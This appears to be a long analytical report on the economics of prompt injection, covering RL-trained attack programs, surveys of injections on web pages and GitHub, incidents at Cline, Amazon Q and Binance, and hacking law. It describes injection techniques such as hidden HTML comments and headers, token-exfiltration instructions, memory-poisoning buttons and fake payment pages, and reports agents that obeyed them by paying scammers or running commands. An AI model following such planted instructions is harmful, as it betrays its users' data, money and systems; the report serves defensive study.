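| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama, fine-tuning | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Qwen, fine-tuning | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |

Each figure is for the most successful of the three attacks. The larger collection did worse in three of the four cases, but only the first difference is large, and the others are one or two tasks. Zorz (2026) notes in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the 40 tasks were unusually hard to defend, because the researchers chose ones where simple attacks had already beaten an unprotected model. The 2,850 additional injections brought no clear benefit, though the results don't show that more data is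 harmful.

He and colleagues think the collections contained the same few tricks in different words. Once an attack program finds a trick that works, such as convincing an agent that the user's task is already finished, it earns the most reward by repeating that trick on other tasks. Both programs had safeguards against repetition, but the safeguards measured differences in wording, which a program can create by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

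To test this explanation, the researchers had a language model describe how each injection diverted the agent, then reduced the descriptions to a list of basic tricks. They scored how well the list explained a set of unfamiliar attacks, from 0 to 1. As RL-Hammer's collection grew, its score leveled off at about 0.20 on Qwen and 0.35 on Llama. PISmith's score stopped improving early in the run. The researchers' own program, which earns an extra reward for successful attacks that use a new trick, reached about 0.60 on Qwen and 0.77 on Llama. A language model did the scoring and the unfamiliar attacks all came from one source, so the exact scores matter less than the finding that the two older programs stopped improving.

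This means the number of injections in a company's training data is a poor measure of how many kinds of attack the company has fixed. A fix that makes the model resist the underlying trick could stop every reworded version at once, so an attacker with a thousand rewordings of one trick in reserve could lose them all.

Results for models trained with He and colleagues' full method support this, at least in tests. Prewritten injections worked less than half a percent of the time on average, and attacks that adapted over about 250 attempts hijacked at most 4 of the 40 difficult tasks. The trained Qwen model completed 65 percent of ordinary tasks, compared with 62 percent for the original. By contrast, fine-tuning Llama on the older collections had cut its completion rate from 40 percent to about 16 percent.

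Even a good repair reaches only the products that adopt it. A company can update a model it hosts for every customer at once, but it can't change copies of an open-weight model that people have downloaded. Sharing the details needed for a repair can also help attackers. Tensor Trust players who saw records of the attacks against them often improved their defenses, and the success rate of similar attacks against them then fell by 24.5 percentage points relative to other players. But the records also gave those players a working injection to use on someone else. *What Victims Take Away* proposes testing reports that describe an attack's technique without printing its full text.

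## Surveys of injections planted on the public web

Several groups have searched public web pages for injections that other people planted, to learn who has tried the attack and why. They found thousands, mostly from pranksters, marketers and website owners who dislike AI crawlers. Attempts to steal money or data were rare, even though planting an injection costs almost nothing.

### The cost of planting one more

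An attacker can plant an injection by commenting on a blog, sending an email, opening a bug report on GitHub, or adding a hidden line to their own web page. None of these requires access to the victim's computer or account, and the text can stay there until an agent reads it. A website owner can also put an injection in the *headers*, lines of technical information that a web server sends with each page and that browsers don't display. Changing one setting can add the injection to every page on the site. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, found about half of their 15,387 injections in headers.

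An injection also needs little upkeep. Khodayari and colleagues looked up older copies of the affected pages in the Internet Archive. Of the pages archived a year earlier, 66 percent already contained an injection at that time.

The marginal cost, c, is therefore close to zero, but the attacker still has other costs. The attacker has to draw agents to the page and needs accounts to publish the text and collect any money, and the operation may collapse once somebody notices it. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a scam that involved all of these costs. The attacker made up a piece of Python software and built a website that looked like its documentation, full of search terms so that agents looking for programming help would find it. Hidden text presented a $3 license as the solution to an error message and linked to a Stripe checkout page, though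 an agent could also pay in cryptocurrency. The attacker had ten GitHub repositories linked to similar sites, and Zscaler published the addresses of all of them.

Zscaler, which sells security software, tested the page on 26 language models. It gave each one a payment tool with no spending limit and no real money, and four of them paid. If those models were equally common among agents that visit the page, each visit would earn the attacker about 46 cents on average. An attacker who had spent $100 on the sites would break even after about 220 visits, but attracting even that many agents with permission to spend money would be hard.

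Nobody has shown that a real agent paid. SC Media reported that the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but not in the amount the page requested. Some agents may have paid by card, which leaves no public record. Zscaler nevertheless described its sandbox results as "measurable real-world impact". An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) said the campaigns had caused financial losses, but Zscaler's post doesn't show that they did.

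### Google's survey

In April 2026 Google published a survey based on Common Crawl, an archive that saves 2 billion to 3 billion web pages each month. Google's researchers first searched for familiar phrases such as "if you are an AI". Most matches came from articles about prompt injection, so the researchers then used Google's Gemini model to classify whether each passage was out of place on its page. People checked the remaining cases.

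Many of the injections were harmless. SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low* describes one with instructions telling AI assistants to tweet like a bird. Some site owners asked AI systems to add useful context to their summaries, and others wanted assistants to call their company the best. Still others tried to keep AI systems away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finished loading.

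A small number of injections were malicious. Some were instructions for the AI to collect credentials and email them to the attacker, and others were commands to delete every file on the user's computer. Google thought the deletion commands were unlikely to work. It also found few signs that data thieves were using the more advanced prompts that security researchers had published in 2025.

Google repeated the scan on several monthly archives and found 32 percent more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. At that pace the number would triple in a year. But the percentage means little because Google did not publish the number of cases. An increase from 50 cases to 66 could easily be chance, unlike an increase from 5,000 to 6,600.

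Google explained the low level of serious activity by comparing the effort attackers needed with what they could gain. Prompt injection had seemed exotic and difficult, and a hijacked AI system often couldn't carry out a harmful action reliably. Google expected both to change. Newer agents can do more, which makes them more valuable targets, and criminals are using their own agents to automate their work. Google predicted that attacks would soon grow in number and sophistication.

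The second half of this explanation is more convincing than the first. Anyone could copy the published data-theft prompts for free, so the search cost, F, can't have been the main obstacle, unless AI companies had already made those prompts useless.

### What people plant, and how often it works

Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 archive, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. They checked the matches by hand, reviewing similar ones as a group, and confirmed 12,075 injections, or about ten per million addresses. These came from only 285 *hosts* (roughly, websites) out of 24.8 million, or one in 87,000. They found another 3,312 injections through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers.

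The number of injections can be much higher than the number of people who planted them. One template, which tells the AI to send its user to a particular website, accounts for 1,262 injections, all on a single host. The table shows the aims of the 15,387 injections, some of which had more than one.

| Aim | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt an AI system or spoil its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
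| Stop AI systems from reusing text or personal data | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Expose a visitor as an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, website or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extract data | 13 | 10 |

Of the 13 attempts to extract data, nine targeted the AI system's own instructions and four targeted secrets. Another 157 injections, included in the first row, contained destructive commands such as one to delete a database.

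Few people planted injections on other people's websites. Comments and similar posts by users accounted for 220 of the 12,075 injections in the archive, or 1.8 percent. Site operators planted 81 percent on their own sites.

The planted injections rarely worked when the researchers tested them. They gave 13 models pages containing 100 of the injections, in four formats, and asked for a summary. The models followed the injection in 81 of the 5,200 runs, or 1.6 percent. Commercial models did so in five of 800 runs. Small models that read the page as plain text were the most vulnerable, at 8 percent. A success could be as minor as a summary in German, and the models had no tools that would have let them do anything worse.

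These rates may be low partly because a search for known phrases mostly finds crude injections. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99 percent of their injections told the AI to abandon its task, which is unsurprising because the search phrases included "ignore previous instructions" and its variants. A phrase search could easily miss subtler injections, such as the $3 license offer and many of those that beat SecPO.

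### Marketers and their tools

Microsoft (2026) found companies using a "Summarize with AI" button to promote themselves. Clicking the button opens the reader's AI assistant with a prefilled prompt, which contains a request to summarize the page and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves that instruction, it may favor the company in later conversations. This technique differs slightly from other indirect injections because the instruction arrives as if the user had typed it.

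Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 such prompts in links sent by email. They came from 31 real companies in 14 industries, including health and finance, and one of the companies was a security vendor. Microsoft said the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behavior that people had reported in its own assistant, Copilot.

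Marketers avoid most of the work and risk that a thief faces. Readers already visit their pages, so marketers don't have to lure agents there. They have nothing stolen to sell, because any benefit comes as ordinary sales. A company that thinks of the button as advertising probably doesn't expect a penalty. A button that takes minutes to add can be worthwhile even if it rarely changes a recommendation.

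Adding the button is easy because free tools provide ready-made code. Microsoft traced the practice to such tools, including CiteMET, which was promoted as a way to "build presence in AI memory". Google also found an elaborate promotional injection, apparently generated by an automated marketing tool.

There is much less evidence of injection tools made by criminals. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) describes kits for Claude Code that sell on criminal forums. Each kit is a file, loaded at the start of every session, that instructs the agent to ignore its safety rules. However, buyers install the file on their own agents to get help with hacking. It isn't designed to hijack anyone else's.

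Criminals do buy other AI tools. Check Point Research also found phishing kits with a built-in language model. More than 19,000 people had paid for WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals, before a breach exposed their payment details. A market for injection kits could therefore exist if criminals wanted them. They may not want them because they see too little money in hijacking agents, or because they find injections easy enough to write without a kit.

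### What security companies report

Companies that sell protection against prompt injection benefit when the threat looks serious, so their figures need careful reading. Sewani described injections that the security company Forcepoint had found on live websites in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* (April 2026). One was an instruction for an AI agent to send $5,000 through PayPal, and another was an instruction to delete files.

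Several of the ten look like jokes or attempts to keep AI systems away. One told the AI that the copyright owner had forbidden it to answer and to write a poem about corn instead. Another asked for the word "cows" throughout the summary, and the code around a third included the label "AI funnies". An injection that Sewani classed as theft of an API key, a password for software, also told the AI not to reveal "the flag". That is the usual name for the answer to a hacking puzzle, so whoever wrote the injection may only have wanted to stop players from cheating. Sewani concluded that in every case "a real-world action executes", but the post gives no evidence that any agent obeyed.

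Sewani also inferred from text shared between sites that several attackers were using the same template or toolkit, and suggested "organized tooling". In Khodayari and colleagues' data, 54 templates account for 95 percent of the injections, and the most common one, a request for random numbers, appears on 373 hosts. But sites can also share text because people copied a line from a blog post or installed the same website software, and Khodayari and colleagues found no evidence of coordination.

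*Fooling AI Agents*, from Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a more plausible crime, in which a page selling fake "military glasses" contained 24 hidden injections. All were meant to get an AI ad reviewer to approve the scam. The attacker knew what kind of agent would read the page, rather than hoping a useful one would come along, and could profit directly from its mistake. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a real ad reviewer.

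Unit 42 rated each injection by what its author wanted, because it had little information about which ones worked. This is a reasonable way to sort intentions, but it doesn't measure risk. For example, a hidden comment telling an AI to "delete your database" received the top rating, "critical", although perhaps no agent would ever obey it.

Adding up the companies' lists would also count some sites twice. The $5,000 PayPal demand appears in both Forcepoint's list and Unit 42's. A fake running-shoe store on Unit 42's list belongs to the network of sites in Zscaler's post. Check Point Research cites Forcepoint's ten cases and the survey by Khodayari and colleagues to support its own figures.

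Check Point Research's detections of long malicious prompts grew about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1 percent of what it observed, while detections of short ones stayed roughly level. Web pages and documents make prompts longer, so the rise could reflect more indirect injection. But the chart omits the number of prompts, and a detector that wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless text would produce the May figure with no attacks. The small detector in *BrowseSafe++* wrongly flagged more than that. A constant rate of false alarms wouldn't explain a fivefold rise, but a change in the detector or in what customers gave their agents to read might.

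### Attacks on GitHub's agents

The newest survey covers GitHub, where hijacking an AI agent could be much more valuable. Software projects there use agents to sort bug reports, review code and run tests, and some of these agents hold passwords or can change the project's code. Anyone with an account can write text that they read. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, examined about 143 million bug reports, proposed code changes and comments, mostly from June to September 2026. Both work for the security company Radware, but they released their detection tool and every finding, so others can check the results.

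They looked for text that GitHub hides from human readers but passes on to agents, mainly HTML comments, which browsers don't display. This let them find injections with unfamiliar wording. When they tried a phrase search on one month of posts, 116 of the 123 candidates were false alarms. They also checked whether hidden text came from a form that the project gives people to fill in. Without that check, they would have blamed the wrong person for 60 percent of the findings that their AI classifiers confirmed.

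They found 2,281 hidden instructions to AI systems:

| Purpose | Number |
|---|---|
| Notes that projects leave for their own agents | about 1,520 |
| Instructions about what an AI reviewer should write | 374 |
| Attempts to restrict, expose or trap agents | 345 |
| Attacks on someone else's agent | 43 |

Attacks made up one in 3.3 million items. Hidden instructions of all kinds more than doubled in four months, from 7.0 to 15.4 per million new items. The published growth rate covers all of these instructions, not just attacks, and the fastest growth was in notes that projects wrote for their own agents.

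The 43 attacks were generally more serious than those on ordinary web pages. More than half targeted agents that a project's maintainers use to sort reports, review code or run tests. One in five named the agent's actual tools or output fields, so the attacker must have studied the project first. In July 2026, for example, someone filed what looked like an ordinary bug report about Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. In a hidden comment, they told the project's own AI agent to copy an access token to a place where a later step might publish it, and to encode the token so that GitHub's automatic filter wouldn't recognize and mask it.

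Nakibly and Babo replayed the attacks on five models. One small, fast model carried out 19 percent of them, or about eight of the 43. No attack worked once the researchers removed HTML comments from the text before the model read it. A project can remove comments with ordinary code, without judging anyone's intentions, though an attacker could then put the instructions in visible text.

### Why serious attacks were rare

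Fewer people tried to steal something with an injection than might be expected if planting one is nearly free. The best explanation is Herley's: even a very cheap mass attack has to earn more than it costs, and there was little to gain.

Suppose a page receives 10,000 visits a month, 100 of them from agents that can spend money. In Khodayari and colleagues' test, commercial models followed injections 0.6 percent of the time. At that rate, an injection that takes $3 from each agent that follows it would earn $1.80 a month, and few criminals would build a website for that amount. With ten times as many visits from such agents, it would earn $18.

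Low reliability is a weaker explanation, because attackers could have used better injections. The emails from Microsoft's LLMail-Inject contest were all public, and they still worked 23 percent of the time when researchers replayed them on GPT-5. If they worked equally well on the page in this example, it would earn $69 a month instead of $1.80. Some products also have no defense at all. In a laboratory test described in *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, Gibney hijacked an unprotected email summarizer every time. Most of the injections in the surveys were far cruder than these, which suggests that the attackers didn't expect enough money to justify more effort. Because few of the injections seriously tested AI companies' defenses, the low number of serious attacks is also poor evidence that those defenses deter anyone.

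Criminals also had easier ways to get the same things. The website selling the fake $3 license asked human visitors to pay too, so the scam could have worked without agents. Check Point Research describes a campaign that stole login details for AI services without having to fool an agent, by taking them from more than 30,000 files that developers had accidentally left exposed online.

Researchers certainly missed some attacks as well. Common Crawl doesn't include private email or most social media, and a website can show an injection only to AI agents and a harmless page to everyone else. Short-lived attacks are also easy to miss. If a crawler visits a page once a month, it will always find a permanent injection but has only about a 1 in 30 chance of finding one that lasts a day. That bias probably makes planted injections look more durable than they are.

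The GitHub study is a good test of whether surveys find few injections only because their detection is poor. Nakibly and Babo collected every public bug report and proposed code change from four months, didn't rely on known phrases, and looked where agents often have valuable access. Attacks in hidden text were still extremely rare. However, the study would have missed instructions in plain view, and researchers have hijacked coding agents using only the title of a proposed change.

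Poor detection matters most for targeted attackers. Someone who wants one accountant's files has no reason to leave an injection on a public page and wait. They would email it to the accountant, and none of these surveys would have found it.

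## Incident reports: targeted, state and ideological attackers

Web surveys rarely find attacks on chosen victims, but some become public when the victim or an outside researcher investigates. A higher cost may not deter these attackers if the payoff is enormous, they want something other than money, or their organization has already budgeted for attacks. Public reports leave out attacks that went unnoticed or that victims kept quiet, so we can't tell from the known cases how common such attackers are.

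### A GitHub issue that led to a rogue release

In January 2026, someone hijacked an AI agent through the title of a GitHub issue, a public bug report or request that anyone with an account can file. The agent belonged to the developers of Cline, a coding assistant with about 5 million installs. Three weeks later, someone published an unauthorized version of Cline.

In *Clinejection*, Adnan Khan (2026) explains how the first attack made the second possible. In December 2025 Cline's developers set up an agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, to sort and answer new issues. Its prompt included each issue's title, and it could run commands, so an attacker could write a title that made it install a package containing the attacker's program. The agent had few permissions, but it shared a store of temporary files with the job that published Cline's nightly test versions. An attacker who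 tampered with those files could take over that job and steal its publishing tokens, which are passwords used by software. These tokens also worked for official releases.

Khan found the flaw in late December and tested it on a copy of the project, where the model followed the injected instructions every time. He reported it to Cline on January 1 and tried four more times to reach the company, but got only a ticket number in reply. But his test copy was public, and Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, found that the attacker had taken the injection from it. On January 28 the attacker copied Cline's code, opened the malicious issue 12 minutes later, and closed it five minutes after that with the title changed to "user error". Khan had also released a free tool that automates the file tampering, and he thinks the attacker may have used it.

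The search cost, F, was therefore close to zero. Chen and colleagues gave their attacker the legitimate prompt when they tested SecPO. The attacker who targeted Cline could also see the prompt, because a public file contained the agent's instructions, its tools and the name of its model.

Khan published his findings on February 9, and Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), the company then replaced its publishing tokens but deleted the wrong one for npm, the service that distributes its command-line program. The next day an anonymous person told Khan by email that stolen credentials still worked. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied that it had replaced them all. On February 17 someone used the remaining token to publish a version that also installed OpenClaw, the agent framework from the HackMyClaw contest. Cline took about eight hours to replace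 it, and LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads in that time.

Bargury is highly confident that the attacker was a bounty hunter. A day earlier, the same account had attacked a test project that the software company New Relic had set up for bounty hunters to attack. OpenClaw is also a legitimate program, and the attacker changed nothing else in Cline. The anonymous warning fits this explanation if the same person sent it, since a thief would have had no reason to warn anyone. Still, bounty hunters don't normally publish altered software to thousands of strangers, and installing an agent with full access to a computer without the owner's consent puts the owner at risk.

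4,000 computers would have sold for $400 to $720 at the price Herley cites, 10 to 18 cents per hijacked computer. A criminal could probably have made far more, because programmers' computers often hold passwords to other companies' systems. There is no sign that this attacker made any money. Curiosity or a wish to show off is enough motive when an attack costs almost nothing.

In Majumdar and Chavan's model, a defender who finds a flaw first wins the race. Khan found this flaw first and told the defender, but an attacker still got in 27 days later. Cline's developers repaired it in half an hour once they gave it their attention. Khan also recommended stopping the agent from running commands and keeping shared temporary files away from any job that held publishing tokens. These changes would have limited the damage even if every injection had worked.

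### A protest inside Amazon's coding tool

In July 2025 someone put a destructive prompt into Amazon's Q Developer extension, which adds an AI assistant to the VS Code editor. *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with 'wiper' prompt* (SC Media, 2025) reports more than 964,000 installs. The person who claimed responsibility told 404 Media that they proposed a change to the extension's public code on July 13 and were then given administrator credentials. The official release of July 17 included their prompt, which gave instructions to wipe the user's files and delete the user's cloud resources.

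The prompt did no known damage. CyberInsider reports that formatting errors kept it from working, and Amazon told Fortune (2025) that the attack had not affected any customer's resources. According to Tom's Hardware, Amazon seems to have removed the prompt and changed its rules for outside contributions on July 18, five days before 404 Media broke the story. Amazon did not publicly advise users to update until after the story appeared.

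The attacker claimed to be exposing "AI security theater". They could have invented that motive afterward, but no other is apparent, since they stole nothing and talked to a reporter. If the claim is true, the reward was the news coverage, and the attacker got it even though the prompt failed. Lowering the success probability, p, doesn't help much when the attacker only needs to get the prompt into the product, even if it deletes no files.

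Training the model to resist injections might not have helped either, because such training teaches a model to distrust outside content, and these instructions shipped inside Amazon's own product. A model trained to rank the developer's instructions above everything else would have had a reason to obey the attacker's.

Making a different step harder might well have worked. The attack apparently took little more than the time to write a proposal, and stricter control over who could change the code would have stopped that route. Nobody can measure what a protest is worth to the protester, but most protesters have little money and no staff, so they may be unable to carry out a more demanding attack even if they are willing to.

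Most people who object to AI protest on their own pages without breaking into anything. The surveys of web pages and GitHub found thousands of instructions meant to keep AI systems away or stop them from reusing text, and some of these are closer to a "no trespassing" sign than to an attack. The people who write them don't need the agent to send anything back, and they may be satisfied if the text inconveniences one crawler a year, so a low success rate probably won't discourage them.

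### The theft from Binance

On October 29, 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group, and North Korea denied it. If the FBI is right, the attacker was a state that wanted money.

The attackers prepared for five months. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, reports that the preparation began in June, when an engineer on Binance's wallet team who was looking for an AI coding tool clicked on a malicious advertisement and installed a tampered version of Homebrew, a common program for installing software. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials, but by then the attackers knew the engineer's role and who else was on the team.

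In September the attackers approached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes several rounds of interviews for a post at a company that did not exist, including a video call with its supposed chief executive. The fake recruiters also shared a social media account full of personal photos and videos to win the engineer's trust. They then sent a coding test that contained malware. On October 20 the attackers used this engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems, and nine days later they started moving money.

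The thieves emptied five wallets of one cryptocurrency in four minutes and then moved on to others. The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Binance received an internal alert about the large transfers and moved to suspend withdrawals. Suspending withdrawals wasn't enough, because the thieves had also changed who was authorized to move funds, and Binance had to devise new procedures to revoke those permissions. The last unauthorized transfer came nearly four hours after the first. By November 3, investigators and other companies had helped freeze or intercept about $2.85 billion, leaving $3.45 billion missing. Binance promised to repay its customers.

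Nobody has published what the attack cost. Suppose 100 people worked on it for five months at $10,000 a month each, or $5 million in total. The missing money alone would be 690 times that. Binance said it had also stopped 57 suspected North Korean threats in 2026. If each of those had also cost $5 million, the 58 attempts together would have cost $290 million, about 8 percent of the missing money. A defense that made every attempt ten times as expensive would still have left the thieves more than $500 million ahead. Most of the 57 attempts were probably much smaller, so these figures likely overstate the thieves' costs. But the figures also leave out the part of the stolen money that thieves lose when they convert it into usable money.

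With a payoff this large, Binance would have done better to limit how much thieves could steal in one break-in. The thieves took about $26 million a minute on average. A cap of $1 million a minute would have held the loss to about $240 million over the same four hours. The cap would have worked only if the stolen credentials couldn't be used to change it, and it would also have delayed honest customers when many wanted to withdraw at once.

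In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, the head of a security company, noted that an engineer who suspects a fake interview has to admit to job hunting on a company laptop to report it. He had no evidence that this happened at Binance. But employees at any company would have the same reason to stay silent, and he suggested promising in advance not to punish anyone who comes forward.

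### Whether a state has used prompt injection

It is still unclear whether any state has used prompt injection against a victim. The Binance theft is an obvious candidate because the attackers used the victim's own AI tool. According to accounts of Binance's report, the attackers used the tool to reach two more computers, but those accounts don't mention injection or explain what the tool did.

The attackers may not have needed an injection. They already controlled an engineer's computer, so they could presumably have given the tool orders as that engineer, without hiding instructions in anything it read. If so, the orders appeared to come from an authorized user, and training the tool to ignore commands in emails and web pages would have made no difference, though narrower permissions might have.

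Segal called the theft the first large publicly known incident to raise the question of what hackers can do with a company's own AI tools. The attacks on Cline and Amazon Q came earlier, so his claim depends on what counts as large. If he is right, no state had been publicly caught in a major attack of this kind before October 2026. The lack of a public case is weak evidence that states haven't tried, because an intelligence agency could send one injection to one official's email agent, and the official might never notice. A government that did notice might not announce it.

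Injection could be especially useful to an attacker who is already inside a network. Krebs on Security (2026) quotes Orca Security researchers warning that hackers could plant instructions in overlooked records that a company's AI agents read. According to Krebs, moving between systems is usually harder than breaking in. An agent that already has access to several systems could make those moves for the attacker.

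States also use AI to prepare their own attacks, which is different from prompt injection. Constantin (2026), in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*, reports that security experts believe North Korean hackers use AI to research targets and deceive them. This makes the attackers' work easier, and it is just as effective against a victim who has no AI agent. A government report that counts such cases therefore does not show how often states try prompt injection or how well agents resist it.

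### Spyware and a budget already committed

Even when a buyer has already decided to pay for mercenary spyware, high prices limit how many people it can target. Mexico's 31 disclosed contracts for NSO Group's spyware came to $61 million, or just under $2 million each. By NSO's leaked price list, $1.95 million would have paid for installation and 110 targets. If every contract had bought that package, Mexico could have targeted about 3,400 people, or one in 38,000 of its population of some 130 million. The real number could be quite different, because the contracts may have had other terms and some of the money may have gone to renewals.

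Those prices protect most Mexicans very well, but they barely protect a newspaper editor whom an official has put at the top of the list. If more secure phones doubled the price, the same $61 million would cover about 1,700 people, half as many as before. The buyer would drop the people it cared about least and still spy on the editor.

This failure differs from the one at Binance, where the thieves could expect to earn back their costs many times over. A spy agency may not expect to earn anything. It has an annual budget and a list of people it wants to watch, and it chooses the targets that give it the most for the money, so a higher cost per attack reduces how many people on the list it reaches. The profit condition also didn't apply to the protester in the Amazon case, who wanted attention and probably had a budget close to zero.

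Binance could have reduced the payoff by limiting how much money anyone could move with one set of credentials. An agency with a fixed budget can still run out of money or time, so making each attack more expensive protects the people near the bottom of its target list. The editor at the top needs a device or an agent that holds little worth stealing, or one that an attacker can't use without someone noticing.

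A prompt injection that beats SecPO costs an estimated $1,320, less than a tenth of what the average target would have cost under those contracts. An agency would hardly notice the expense. It would care more about whether the attempt could alert the target and how much staff time it took.

### Limited staff and the cheapest route

Even a rich attacker has a limited number of skilled people. Suppose an agency has 20 teams and each operation takes a team five months, as the one against Binance did. The agency can then run 48 operations a year. If better defenses double the time each operation takes, it can run only 24, and 24 possible victims escape. On this view, raising attacker cost is worthwhile even against states, because it forces them to choose between targets.

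The Binance attackers seem to have economized in this way. With billions of dollars at stake, they used a malicious advertisement, a fake recruiter and a booby-trapped coding test. Michael Barnhart, a researcher at the security company DTEX, told Reuters that experts had warned about fake job interviews for years. Segal said that every step except the internal AI tool was a classic technique that didn't need an AI model. None of these accounts mentions an expensive zero-day exploit. This is consistent with Trend Micro's argument that cost-conscious state attackers prefer cheap flaws in office firewalls.

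Krebs describes another attacker who looked for easy targets. In early 2026 a Russian-speaking hacker with limited skills used several commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewalls in at least 55 countries in five weeks. Amazon investigated and found that the hacker moved on whenever a network was well defended. But Amazon was describing an individual with thousands of possible victims, not a state with one victim in mind. By contrast, attackers kept targeting Binance. Barnhart said the 57 attempts the company had stopped showed that it was "just getting barraged", and the attackers who lost their first foothold in June were back by September with a better plan.

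An attacker who wants a particular victim will look for the cheapest way in, so the victim's protection depends on the cost of that route. If a fake recruitment campaign against a company costs $200,000 and an injection that reaches the same systems costs $1,320, the attacker will use the injection. Raising the injection's cost to $200,000 would make the company about 150 times as expensive to attack, but raising it further, to $2 million, would add no protection because the attacker would use the recruitment campaign instead.

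An AI company could make injection very expensive and its customer could still lose everything to a fake recruiter. Preventing that loss would require a different defense, which might be cheap. Segal advised engineers never to run a stranger's code on a work computer and to use a disposable virtual machine instead, a simulated computer that the engineer deletes afterward. He said this costs nothing and would defeat a booby-trapped coding test even if the engineer never suspected the recruiter.

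## Legal cases: identifying and punishing attackers

Punishment adds to an attacker's costs only if somebody can identify the attacker, arrest them and convict them. The probability q in the expected penalty qL is therefore the product of the chances of these three steps. Suppose investigators identify one attacker in five, police can arrest a quarter of those, and courts convict 60 percent of the people arrested. Then q is 3 percent, and a punishment that costs the attacker $100,000 adds $3,000 to the expected cost of the attack. If the attacker lives in a country that won't hand over its citizens, the chance of arrest is close to zero, so the expected penalty is also close to zero, even if the evidence is strong and the sentence is long.

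### Injected text under American hacking law

The main American law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. *A Legal Risk Taxonomy for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists three elements of one offense under the act: the defendant accessed a protected computer, did so without authorization or beyond the authorization they had, and obtained information from it. Prison terms under the act range from 1 to 20 years.

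Indirect prompt injection fits the second element awkwardly. An agent that forwards tax documents has its owner's permission to open the mailbox, and the attacker who wrote the email never logged in to anything. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer had not exceeded his authorized access when he used his own valid login to look up a license plate for money. The Court treated each part of a computer as having a gate that is either open or closed to a person, whatever their purpose. *Ignore Prior Instructions*, Khanna's undergraduate essay for the Cornell Policy Review, argues that this leaves a gap in the law, because the attacker plants text in their own content and the agent then passes through every gate with valid credentials.

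The law professor Ido Kilovaty takes the opposite view in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime* (2024). He argues that a model's restrictions are a gate made of code, so deliberately getting around them is access without authorization. He was writing mainly about direct injection, where users trick a chatbot into producing forbidden material. He concedes that the legal scholar Orin Kerr would count only a "real barrier" as a gate, not a "speed bump", and it is unclear which one a model's training is. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) is more skeptical, because getting past a filter on content you may lawfully use looks like misuse, which *Van Buren* excluded from the CFAA.

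That objection is much weaker for indirect injection. A chatbot's user has an account, but a stranger who sends an email has no right to see anything in the recipient's mailbox. Another federal statute punishes anyone who "willfully causes" an act that would be a crime if they did it themselves. Prosecutors could plausibly argue that the stranger read the mailbox through the agent, though this argument is untested. They could also answer Khanna's point that an agent can't have criminal intent, because the intent that matters would be the stranger's. Aiding and abetting would fit worse, since it requires somebody else to have committed the crime.

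The CFAA also punishes anyone who knowingly transmits "a program, information, code, or command" and so intentionally causes damage without authorization. This offense doesn't require access, so *Van Buren* matters much less. Khanna doubts that ordinary language counts as a command, but the statute also lists "information". *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) similarly argued that prosecutors could treat images altered to fool a bank's software as transmitted code.

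The statute defines damage as harm to the integrity or availability of data or systems. An injection that deletes files clearly causes damage, but one that only copies them may not. A defendant who put the injected text on a web page could also argue that they transmitted nothing to the victim because the agent fetched it, an argument that isn't available to someone who emailed the text.

Kilovaty also asks how courts would value the information an attacker obtains, because a value above $5,000 can turn a misdemeanor into a felony. Acting for private financial gain is also enough for a felony, even if the information, such as stolen tax documents, might sell for only a few dollars.

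### Britain, Brazil and fraud law

The wording of Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 suits indirect injection better. Section 1 makes it a crime to cause a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to data, if the person knows the access is unauthorized. The attacker only has to cause the agent's computer to act. Section 3 covers unauthorized acts that impair a computer or its data, including acts the defendant causes. It carries up to ten years in prison, compared with two under section 1.

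In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager had sent a former employer about five million emails, and the High Court held that the company's consent to receive email didn't extend to messages meant to disrupt its system. The same reasoning could apply to an email written to hijack the agent that reads it, even if the attacker argues that anyone with an email address agrees to receive email.

Brazil's penal code punishes anyone who invades another person's device to obtain, alter or destroy data without permission. A 2021 law dropped the requirement that prosecutors also prove the defendant violated a security mechanism. In a prompt injection case, they would still have to persuade a judge that text can "invade" a device. A technical note from CIJMG (2026), a research center for the courts of Minas Gerais, concludes that the existing penal and civil procedure codes fully apply to prompt injection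 in court papers.

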